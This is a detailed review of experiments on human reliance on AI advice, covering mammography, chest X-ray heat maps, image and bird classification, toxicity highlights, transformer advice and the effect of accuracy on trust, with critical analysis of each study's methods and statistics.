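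With AI, readers agreed with about 61% of the system's mistakes of each kind, so the traditional count would give the same over-reliance rate for missed cancers and false alarms. But alone, readers had missed only 29% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 79% of the healthy cases. The AI's mistakes apparently made them much worse at finding cancers and better at clearing healthy women.

One likely reason is that a reader can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot. A missed cancer has no mark, so the reader would have to search the whole image to find it, and the lack of a warning makes a search seem unnecessary. The scores may also have mattered, because the system marked any region that scored 10 or more, and a reader could reasonably take a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a healthy case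 with two marks of 35 and one of 10. Six of the ten readers flagged it without AI, but only two did with AI. The study counts this case as a false alarm, but the readers may have understood the marks to mean that cancer was unlikely.

Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to flag anything in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI marked. Nobody read the mammograms twice without AI, so the study can't separate such a shift from the effect of the advice. Results for the 26 cancers that the AI correctly marked would help distinguish the two, because a general shift should have lowered sensitivity there too.

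Eye tracking provides some evidence that readers searched less. On the cancers that the AI had missed, they fixed their eyes on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it (p = 0.03). Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), takes this as explaining the fall in sensitivity, but a 6% drop in fixations seems small next to a 32-point drop in cancers found. (Readers' fixations also became slightly shorter. The conference abstract reports this for false alarms, and AuntMinnie's account of the journal article reports it for missed cancers.)

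Radiologists can pay less attention to most of an image without making worse decisions. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, they were better at distinguishing the women who had cancer from those who didn't. They also looked more at the areas the AI had flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Looking mainly at flagged areas can be efficient, but it is dangerous if the AI often misses cancers.

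In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### What a heat map shows

Designers often add a saliency map, or heat map, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's prediction. The simplest method calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for the predicted category, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. SmoothGrad averages the results of this calculation over several copies of the image with random noise added, which gives a cleaner map.

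Grad-CAM, another common method, uses the network's last convolutional layer. By this stage, the network has recorded how strongly various patterns appear in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives each pattern a weight based on how much it affects the score, then calculates the brightness of each place:

$$\text{brightness at place } j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_{kj}\Big)$$

Here $A_{kj}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at place $j$, and $w_k$ is the pattern's weight. Suppose two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. If their strengths at one place are 4 and 1, the brightness there is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. If their strengths at another place are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6 and that place stays dark.

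On a saliency map, the viewer sees the bright spot but not which pattern produced it. If the network has mistaken the edge of a rib for the edge of a tumour, the spot can look just as it would over a real tumour. Pesapane tells trainee radiologists that a saliency map shows "where, not why", and warns that the map can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

A map can therefore expose a mistake only if the network used the wrong part of the image and the viewer recognises this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately biased some of their models and showed clinicians maps that highlighted areas of the chest X-ray unrelated to the disease. Michigan Engineering describes one model that the researchers trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. Its map for one patient highlighted the collar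 bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density is a sign of age. Although pneumonia is a lung disease and this patient didn't have it, some clinicians still diagnosed it.

The experiment randomly assigned 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without heat maps. Each person read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two descriptions came without AI predictions, six came with them, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The figures in the table are this baseline plus the changes that The Hospitalist reported.

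| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without maps and 9.1 points with them, so the maps prevented at most about a fifth of the loss. Most of the loss without maps came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more diseases that patients didn't have. Jabbour said the researchers had expected clinicians to notice the misplaced highlights and stop relying on the predictions.

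Clinicians may not have studied the maps, or may not have known what the colours meant. They could also have seen the strange highlights and assumed that the network had detected something they had missed. That assumption can be right, so a doctor can't treat every unexpected highlight as a mistake. Tschandl and colleagues' network was much better than experts at recognising pigmented actinic keratosis, a condition linked to sun damage. Grad-CAM maps highlighted the skin around the lesion, which often shows this damage, more for this diagnosis than for others. When the researchers taught medical students to look there too, the students' diagnoses improved.

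Tschandl and colleagues could also compare heat maps across categories to look for a pattern, which someone with a single patient cannot do. Heat maps may be more useful for studying a network in this way than for checking one prediction.

Trials of the maps as an aid to individual diagnosis have been less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Because the neurosurgeons went through the conditions in sequence, some of the gain with the prediction may have come from looking at the scan again.

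Visual explanations can still help in some settings. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came with a visual annotation on the X-ray. An annotation can help doctors find a real abnormality, even if it doesn't help them recognize wrong advice.

### Neglect or reasonable caution?

Radiologists can also give a network too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without a network's predictions. The predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. The researchers concluded that radiologists partly underweighted the network's information relative to their own and failed to account for the overlap between the two sources.

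To show that someone has neglected advice, researchers need to know how far she should have moved. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{own odds} \times \frac{P(\text{AI output} \mid \text{disease, own estimate})}{P(\text{AI output} \mid \text{no disease, own estimate})}$$

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The network gives an output that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If this evidence is independent of her own, the odds should rise to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. If she settles on 30%, she seems to have used about half of the information.

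But she and the network may be responding to the same shadow on the X-ray. Among patients for whom she would also estimate a 20% chance of disease, the network's output might be only 1.7 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. The odds should then rise from 1:4 to about 1.7:4, a 30% chance, so she is right to be cautious, because moving to 43% would count the shadow twice.

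This is why the formula includes her own estimate in both the numerator and the denominator. A researcher who knew only the network's overall accuracy could mistake sensible caution for neglect. The two errors that Agarwal and colleagues identified can also mask each other, because people who underweight the network adjust their estimates too little, while ignoring the overlap makes them adjust too much.

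### Noisy photographs of everyday things

People without medical training are experts at recognising everyday objects and animals. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) used this skill to test reliance on VGG-19, a convolutional network. Participants sorted 256 photographs, distorted by different amounts of noise, into 16 categories such as boat, clock and elephant.

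The researchers trained three versions of the network for different lengths of time, to make one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. They recruited 132 people, 44 for each version. For 192 of the photographs, participants saw each category shaded a darker green the more confident the network was in it. They worked alone on the other 64. Participants stated their confidence in every answer and then learned the correct answer.

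Help from any of the three versions made people more accurate, even when the network was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy came close to an upper bound that counts an answer as correct if either the person or the network would have been right alone. Participants must therefore usually have picked the correct answer when only one of the two was right.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people did well because they had a good sense of their own ability, thought harder when stating their confidence and learned about the network from the feedback. The experiment didn't test these reasons separately. People also had to classify four out of five noisy images correctly to take part, which excluded those who were careless or struggled with the task.

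The researchers conclude that participants showed no automation bias, which in their analysis means always choosing the network's answer. This test is rather weak because people could follow many wrong answers without following all of them. With the two better versions of the network, participants' accuracy was fairly close to the network's, so comparing the two is less informative about how often participants followed its mistakes.

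The one-stage design makes those mistakes hard to count, because nobody gave a first answer to the photographs that came with advice. However, other participants had classified the same photographs alone, and this allows a rough estimate. Suppose 60% of people get a group of photographs right without help, but only 45% do when they see a wrong prediction. If a share $q$ of people simply take the network's answer, and the rest answer as they would have alone, then

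$$0.60 \times (1-q) = 0.45$$

and $q$ is 0.25. This assumes that people who would have been right take the advice as readily as those who would have been wrong, which is probably false, since people who recognise an object tend to be surer of themselves.

The Tejeda experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues re-plotted used a more sophisticated model to infer how much people relied on the AI without asking them to answer on their own first. The researchers tested the model both with and without that first answer, and its predictions closely matched what people did.

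### Birds and similar birds

Identifying bird species falls somewhere between recognising everyday objects and reading medical scans, because most people can see a bird clearly without knowing its species. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, by Casolin, Salim and Newell, used this task to compare two kinds of explanation, with 274 participants in a two-stage design. Each participant named the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. The AI was right about seven of the 12, and participants were told only that it was about as accurate as an average person.

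One group saw a heat map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. A second group saw the two training photographs the network treated as most similar to the one in question, and a third saw heat maps on those two photographs. The rest saw only the prediction.

| | First answers correct | Final answers correct | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 0.41 | 0.89 |
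| Heat map | 61.4% | 65.5% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Similar birds | 58.1% | 65.4% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Similar birds with heat maps | 57.8% | 63.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

People who saw photographs of similar birds accepted more of the correct advice than people who saw only a heat map, but abandoned more of their own correct answers than people who saw the prediction without an explanation. Both differences were significant when the researchers combined the two groups that saw similar birds. This pattern is consistent with the photographs making all advice more convincing without helping people judge it. The heat map alone made no significant difference compared with the prediction alone.

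The way the software chooses the photographs may explain this. It looks for training images that produce similar activity in the network's last convolutional layer. If the network mistakes one species of sparrow for another, the photographs will often show the wrong species, because they come from the same internal comparison that led to the mistake. Someone who doesn't know either species well will see two birds that look much like the one in question and take them as confirmation.

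A second task showed that people could use the photographs to predict the network's answers. Participants saw new pictures with an explanation but no prediction, and guessed what the network would answer. When the network was wrong and both of the similar birds shown belonged to the species it would name, people with photographs guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more accurately than people with heat maps. They could have done this by naming the birds in the examples, without understanding why the network had chosen them. Either way, being able to predict the network's answer didn't lead them to reject its mistakes.

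Casolin and colleagues chose their analyses after seeing the data, and each participant saw only five wrong recommendations, so the results need confirming in another sample. An earlier study they review, by Chen and colleagues (2023), seems to disagree with theirs, as it found that people were more accurate with examples than with highlighted features. But Chen's examples came with the true answer and the network's prediction, while Casolin's had no labels. Labels can show a user that the network has misjudged similar cases, which is a much better reason to doubt it than an unlabelled photograph gives.

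People may also learn about the task. In a 2023 experiment with 100 participants and photographs of birds, Schemmer and colleagues found a link between how much people learned and how appropriately they relied on the AI.

In another bird experiment, Morrison and colleagues (2024) varied whether the explanations were correct and how assertively the AI gave its advice. Casolin and colleagues report that examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. For instance, if a network names a bird correctly but shows photographs of another species, a user who judges the prediction by its explanation will reject a correct answer. She then relies too little on the AI, even though she checked its advice in the way a designer might want.

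Among Morrison's participants, experts were more likely than others to be misled when the AI gave a wrong answer with examples that matched it. In the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, by contrast, experienced readers did better. Morrison's experts may have been misled because they knew enough to find the resemblance between two similar species meaningful, while novices paid less attention to it. The AI was also far more accurate than many participants, so following it was generally a good strategy.

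### How one kind of network produces both errors

Researchers who study wrong advice often include far more of it than a network would normally give. The AI was wrong on 12 of Dratsch's 40 test mammograms, 28 of Taib's 60 and five of Casolin's 12 bird photographs. The share of wrong advice affects whether people seem to rely on the network too much or too little.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, and the network's mistakes are unrelated to hers. When only the network is right, she switches to its answer 60% of the time, so her RAIR is 0.60. When only she is right, she keeps her answer 70% of the time, so her RSR is 0.70. In all other cases, she keeps her answer.

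| Network's accuracy on the test cases | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.2 points | 2.1 points | 84.1% |
| 50% | 9.0 points | 10.5 points | 68.5% |

On the first set of cases, the doctor does about six points worse than the network alone, so a researcher might report that doctors don't use AI enough. On the second, she does slightly worse than she would have without AI, so the same researcher might warn of automation bias. But the way she responds to right advice and to wrong advice doesn't change between the sets. The network could also be the same, since the researcher can produce the second set by selecting more of the cases it gets wrong.

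Doctors would probably become more suspicious of a network as its mistakes accumulated, if they could recognise them. Tejeda's participants could recognise mistakes because they knew what a bicycle looked like and learned the right answer each time. A radiologist may not find out for months that she and the network have both missed a cancer.

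## Recurrent networks and transformers on text

People in these experiments followed a good deal of wrong advice from networks about film reviews and angry comments, even though anyone who can read can judge such texts and the advice should be about as easy to check as advice about photographs of everyday objects. Highlighting words did little to stop them from following it.

### How a recurrent network reads

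The state of a recurrent network is the list of numbers it updates after every word. In the simplest design, the new state $h_t$ combines the old one with the numbers $x_t$ that represent the current word:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and $U$, and the function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero. For each word, the network halves the state, adds the word's value and takes the tanh of the sum. The values are 0.2 for "you", 0 for "are" and 0.8 for "wrong". Reading "you are wrong" takes the state to 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.69. Reading "wrong you are" takes it to 0.66, then 0.49, then 0.24. The network therefore responds to word order, which the support vector machine for hotel reviews ignored.

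But nobody could work backwards from 0.24 to the words, because a single word with a value of 0.24 would produce almost the same number. A real network's state often contains hundreds of numbers, few of which have a meaning anyone can name. The state would give a user nothing to check, so designers show only the predicted category, a confidence score or some highlighted words.

### Toxic comments with and without highlights

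In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested highlights from a recurrent model on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In the model, which they introduced in *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), one recurrent network picks out words and another makes a prediction from those words alone. During training, an adversarial component searches the discarded words for signs of toxicity, which pushes the model to pick out everything toxic. The highlights therefore show exactly which words the prediction came from, which LIME can only estimate, but they don't show how the network combined those words.

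The researchers first asked 108 people whether comments were toxic, with 54 people rating each comment. Another 480 people then predicted what share of the raters had called each comment toxic, choosing between four ranges (under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and over 75%). Each participant judged 48 comments in a one-stage design. The researchers included many of the network's mistakes so that participants would have errors to detect. The network was right about 37.5% of these comments, compared with 86% of an ordinary sample. Participants read that it was "not entirely reliable".

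| Help | Correct | Matched the network's prediction | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| Network alone | 37.5% | | 39.6% | 22.9% |

The paper calls the last two columns false negative and false positive rates. A false negative rate is normally the share of toxic comments judged harmless, and a false positive rate is the share of harmless comments judged toxic. Here, both columns must be shares of all answers, because they add up to 100% with the percentage of correct answers.

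Seeing the prediction raised agreement with the network by ten percentage points (p < 0.001), and adding highlights made no difference to agreement or accuracy. The over-reliance rate can't be calculated exactly from the table, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction can still choose another wrong answer, but it can be bounded. For people who saw only the prediction, let $r$ and $w$ be the shares of all their answers that matched a right and a wrong prediction. Then $r + w = 0.535$. Only 37.5% of predictions were right, so $r$ is at most 0.375 and $w$ is at least 0.16. These people answered correctly 52.5% of the time, so they correctly rejected a wrong prediction in $0.525 - r$ of cases. That share plus $w$ can't exceed the 62.5% of predictions that were wrong, so $w$ is at most about 0.32. Over-reliance, counted in the traditional way as the share of wrong predictions that people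 matched, was therefore between 26% and 51%. Some of this was coincidence, since people who never saw the predictions matched 43% of them.

Highlights on their own changed the kind of mistake people made. Too-low ratings rose from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = 0.004) and too-high ratings fell from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.034). Among people who also saw the prediction, too-low ratings again rose and too-high ratings fell with highlights, but these changes could be due to chance (p = 0.39 and 0.29).

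A likely reason is that the network highlights little or nothing in a comment it scores as harmless. People given highlights tended to agree less with predictions that a comment was toxic and more with predictions that it was not. Without a highlighted phrase to question, they may have read the comment less closely. The mammogram readers who missed unmarked cancers may have behaved similarly.

In the toxicity experiment, one group saw the recurrent network's predictions with highlights from a different model, a logistic regression that scores each word separately. This group was right 51.8% of the time, about the same as people who saw the network's own highlights (p = 0.96). In the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, words from a support vector machine helped more than words from BERT. But about half of the toxicity comments had few or no highlights in either version, so that experiment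 could easily have missed a difference.

Adding highlights to the prediction reduced the time people took per comment from 11.9 to 9.9 seconds (p = 0.032), about the same as people took with no help. This may be useful to a team that moderates thousands of comments, provided the time saved doesn't come from skipping the unmarked text.

Explanations in full sentences may work better than highlights for this task, because a sentence can state an insult that no single word in the post contains. *BiasX* (2023) reports an experiment with over 450 participants in which written explanations helped people detect subtly toxic posts, and contrasts this with the results for highlights.

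The evidence on recurrent networks comes mainly from one experiment, in which the network was much less accurate than the people it advised. The results may not apply to a network that processes a patient's hourly heart rate and blood pressure, because the highlights would mark stretches of time instead of words and the users would be trained clinicians.

### A transformer about as accurate as its users

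In most earlier experiments, like those on hotel reviews, the model was much more accurate than the participants, so explanations could improve decisions just by persuading people to agree with it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) prevented this by choosing questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. The model was RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text and then trained further for each task. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered four-option logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT).

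The experiment used a one-stage design with about 100 people in each group. Participants learned after each question whether they were right. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment measured what explanations add to a confidence score.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Model's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
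| People's accuracy in a pilot study | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Overall effect of explaining the recommendation | Not significant (p = 0.24) | Not significant (p = 0.22) | Not significant (p = 0.64) |
| Effect when the model was wrong | Less accurate | About 5% more accurate | Less accurate |
| People who said they mostly ignored the AI | 23% | 30% | 11% |

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The model was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews, and people with confidence scores got 44.5 right on average. Even if they accepted all 42 right recommendations, they must have rejected an average of at least 2.5 of the eight wrong ones, so over-reliance was at most roughly 69%.

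Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Their results support this for beer reviews and LSAT questions, where people with explanations did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The book review results don't support it, because people with explanations did slightly better when the model was wrong.

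The researchers suggest that the model's mistakes about books were obvious, so people learned to ignore it. One participant described giving up on its advice after two wrong answers. But they also report that the model's errors overlapped with people's own errors more on books than on the other tasks, which would make the model's errors harder to notice. These can't both be the main explanation.

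The LSAT result is also weak evidence about transformers, because the model didn't write the explanations. One of the researchers condensed them from a test-preparation book and wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options. Participants therefore read a skilled human argument for whichever answer the model had chosen, and some unsurprisingly found it convincing.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both sides when the model was unsure. In each set, the software highlighted words for and against the recommendation in the 25 reviews where the model was least confident, and only supporting words in the other 25. Splitting the reviews by confidence located mistakes well, since seven of the model's eight errors fell in the low-confidence half. People agreed with the model less often in that half, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

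Doubting the model may not have been enough on its own, perhaps for the same reason as in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment. The model was still right about 72% of the low-confidence reviews, and people may well have found those reviews hard too.

### People who overrate their own reasoning

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they did. They gave 249 people similar logic questions in a two-stage design. The researchers simulated part of the adviser by choosing which recommendations would be wrong, two in each set of six. A trained transformer supplied the highlighted phrases that half of the participants saw. These highlights had no significant effect.

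After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help. The table groups participants by whether their estimate was too low, accurate or too high.

| | Too low | Accurate | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Disagreements in which people switched | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

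People who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often and accepted much less of its good advice. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's ability leads to under-reliance, which is plausible but hard to establish with this comparison. Suppose everybody guesses that they got four answers right. Those who got two right then count as overrating themselves and those who got six right as underrating themselves, although they all rate their ability the same. The group counted as overrating themselves would be full of people who had used the advice badly, because using it badly lowers the score.

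The RSR figures also fit poorly with overconfidence. Someone who is too sure of herself should hold on to her right answers as firmly as her wrong ones. Yet the people who overrated themselves kept only 27% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. (Each person saw just two wrong recommendations in this set, so these scores rest on very few decisions.)

Half of the participants then took a four-question tutorial that gave feedback and explained in writing why any wrong answers were wrong. Among those who had overrated themselves, RAIR rose from 0.24 to 0.36 and RSR from 0.29 to 0.52, although neither change met the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Among those who had underrated themselves, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, RAIR from 0.68 to 0.45 and RSR from 0.72 to 0.30. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led this second group to overestimate their ability,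 or discouraged them from relying on the AI by exposing its mistakes.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern even if the tutorial did no harm. A group selected partly for good luck on six questions will usually do worse on the next six, and a group selected partly for bad luck will usually do better. The two groups ended up with nearly the same accuracy, 0.55 and 0.51. This before-and-after comparison covers only people who had the tutorial. When the researchers compared everyone who had it with everyone who hadn't, they found no significant effect on any measure.

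Ma and colleagues' study of income predictions offers better evidence for the link between self-knowledge and reliance. Helping people judge their own accuracy reduced under-reliance. The AI in that study was a logistic regression, so the link, if it holds, isn't limited to transformers.

### Second opinions on film reviews

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied second opinions on a model's advice in three preregistered experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people from Mechanical Turk. In a one-stage design, participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. A version of RoBERTa gave the advice and classified 15 of the reviews correctly. The second opinions came from workers who had judged the same reviews earlier without AI. Some participants saw opinions from workers who agreed with the model 77% of the time, while others saw opinions from workers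 who agreed about half the time or 30% of the time.

In the first experiment, everyone outside the control group saw a second opinion with every review. Lu and colleagues report regression coefficients, which correspond to these approximate rates for a typical participant and review. The ranges cover the three kinds of worker.

| Second opinion | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
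| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agreed with the model | 83–84% | 64–71% |
| Disagreed with the model | 67–73% | 49–59% |

A dissenting opinion from another worker made people less willing to follow the model, whether the model was right or wrong. Surprisingly, an opinion that agreed with the model didn't make them more willing. When the model was wrong, they followed it less often even if the other worker had made the same mistake. Perhaps seeing two opinions reminded people that they could form their own.

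Overall, second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, with no significant change in accuracy. With workers who usually agreed with the model, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so over 20 reviews, people made 0.6 fewer mistakes on the five wrong recommendations but 0.9 more on the 15 right ones. If people responded in the same way to any model, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the model was right less than about 66% of the time.

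Some participants in the second experiment were told that the opinions came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference, so the content of the opinion seems to have mattered more than its source. However, all the opinions came from the human workers, and a real second model might make different mistakes.

In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. Having the button still increased under-reliance and did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Only 75 people clicked it. For 31 of them, the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the model. Lu and colleagues compared these 31 with control participants who were similar in age, education and other characteristics. The 31 followed 47% of wrong recommendations, compared with 61% in the matched group (p = 0.009), and their under-reliance was not significantly higher.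 This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who ask for a second opinion are probably more careful anyway, and matching them on characteristics such as education doesn't remove that difference.

Most participants in the first experiment must have skimmed the reviews. The median participant finished in 176 seconds, although the 20 reviews contained at least 5,600 words. Even with no time spent answering, that is about 1,900 words a minute, several times faster than people normally read. The results may therefore describe how people weigh two pieces of advice when they have hardly formed a view themselves. A moderator or doctor who had studied the case might respond differently.

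### Language models as advisers

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied reliance over 30 consecutive questions, with doctors making diagnoses and lay people answering science questions. Participants answered each question before and after seeing the advice, then learned the right answer and rated their trust. The main experiments used a simulated assistant. When doctors' first answers differed from the advice, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% at other times. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. Showing participants arguments for the advice when trust was low, and against it when trust was high, reduced both kinds of error. They report that this also worked with a real large language model. The direction of an argument also mattered in Li and colleagues' experiments,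 where GPT-4's comments reduced over-reliance only after software had selected which ones people read. In both studies, fluent arguments moved people towards whichever answer they supported, much as the written explanations for LSAT questions had done.

Researchers can calculate such rates because the assistant picks one option from a fixed list, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. Suppose a doctor asks about a patient and gets a paragraph that names the right disease but recommends an unsuitable test and a wrong dose. She accepts the disease and the test but corrects the dose. If each claim counts separately, she followed one of two wrong claims, and her over-reliance is 50%. If the paragraph counts as one piece of wrong advice, the rate is 0% or 100%, depending on how much she has to change before it counts as a rejection. RAIR and RSR are no easier to apply, because her own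 first answer may match the paragraph on the disease and differ on everything else. If she asks a follow-up question, the advice changes, so two doctors who started with the same case may no longer be judging the same advice.

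## Accuracy, effort and the order of advice as causes of reliance

The support vector machine for hotel reviews was right 87% of the time, while the recurrent network for toxic comments was right on about 37.5% of the comments participants judged. If people follow one of these models more than the other, the cause could be either its accuracy or its type. People may also follow advice because checking it takes too much effort, or because they saw it before forming their own view. Researchers have tested the effects of accuracy, effort and order without comparing different types of model.

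### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied the accuracy they claimed for a model and the accuracy participants saw. Both affected how much people trusted the model, and the effect of the claim depended on the accuracy they then saw. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, cite evidence that a claim of accuracy affects reliance less than seeing the model get things right.

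It is sensible to ignore a model's stated accuracy after seeing it do much worse. Suppose someone reads that a model is 90% accurate and then sees it get 12 out of 20 cases right. A model with 90% accuracy would get 12 or fewer right in less than one in 2,000 such runs.

Readers also have to understand what a stated accuracy means. Lai and Tan's participants followed a model more even when they read that it was only 50% accurate. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tried to make the figure clearer with analogies in two loan-prediction studies, with 281 and 248 participants, but the analogies didn't help people rely on the system more appropriately in either study. To decide when to rely on a model that is right 80% of the time, people also need to know how often they are right themselves, and the researchers suggest that participants overestimated their own ability at the task.

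*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate, and varied how faithfully the explanations reflected the classifier. Accuracy influenced trust more than the faithfulness of the explanations did. The paper's trust score measures how far people changed their answers towards the classifier's and away from the truth, so it is closer to a measure of over-reliance. More accurate classifiers always scored at least as high as less accurate ones.

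A model can have a higher over-reliance rate because it is more accurate. Suppose people follow 60% of the wrong recommendations from a neural network that is 97% accurate, and 40% of those from a decision tree that is 76% accurate. Over 100 cases, they follow fewer than two wrong recommendations from the network and nearly ten from the tree, yet a table of over-reliance rates would make the network look more dangerous.

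### Good and bad advice about where to drill

Solans and colleagues tested whether people adjust their reliance to a model's accuracy. Their 435 participants played a game of drilling for oil on three maps, with 25 clicks on each. A click showed how much oil a square held, and neighbouring squares held similar amounts. Drilling in a forest cost extra.

A linear model fitted to 20 random test drills suggested a square before each click. The researchers made two less accurate versions by shifting its suggestions by random distances, so all three came from the same type of model.

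| Accuracy of the advice | Model alone: median score per click | Players with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 | 70 |
| Medium | 48 | 75 |
| High | 74 | 77 |

Players clicked closer to the suggestions when the advice was more accurate. With the least accurate version, they soon clicked about as far from the suggestions as two random squares are from each other. Solans and colleagues conclude that people behaved mostly rationally, relying on the advice neither too much nor too little.

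Distance is a weak measure of reliance here, because a player who ignored a good adviser would still choose spots near its suggestions once she had found the oil. The scores are better evidence that players used the advice well. Their median scores on the easy, medium and hard maps were 88, 71 and 62 with advice, and 80, 66 and 61 without it. Even the best version of the model scored 69, 65 and 60 alone, so this is a rare case of complementarity.

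Good judgement was easier in the game than in most real work, because players saw the result of each click immediately and a bad suggestion wasted at most one of their 25 clicks.

In a questionnaire, the players' median acceptance of the model differed by less than five points on a 40-point scale between the three versions, even though they largely ignored the worst one. An organisation that relied on such a survey might not notice that its model had stopped working.

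The researchers also tested a biased adviser that ignored the cost of drilling in forests, and told players about this flaw. When forests were cheap to drill, players scored 74 per click with the biased adviser and 75 with an unbiased one. When forests were expensive to drill, the scores were 71 and 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper's discussion reverses the direction of this second result. The bias may have done little harm because players could see the forests and avoid them.

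### Mistakes on one task, reliance on another

Some models do several jobs, and people may judge one job by another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed from the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. The first crop was easy:

$$\text{water} = 40 + 0.1 \times \text{sunshine} + 0.9 \times \text{wind} + \text{random error}$$

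For one crop, participants knew that wind mattered most and that temperature did not matter. For the other crop, all three inputs mattered and participants had to work out the pattern themselves.

Participants first studied the AI's predictions and errors in 20 examples and made ten practice predictions with feedback. Then, in ten rounds for money, they chose for each crop whether to use their own prediction or delegate the decision to the AI. They didn't see the AI's answer before choosing, so they had no specific advice to judge.

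The AI sometimes performed as well as possible on both crops and sometimes made large mistakes on one. The table shows how often people delegated the crop on which it performed as well as possible.

| Crop delegated | Random error in the water needed | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large and rare | 52% | 41% |
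| Hard | Small and constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large and rare | 71% | 82% |

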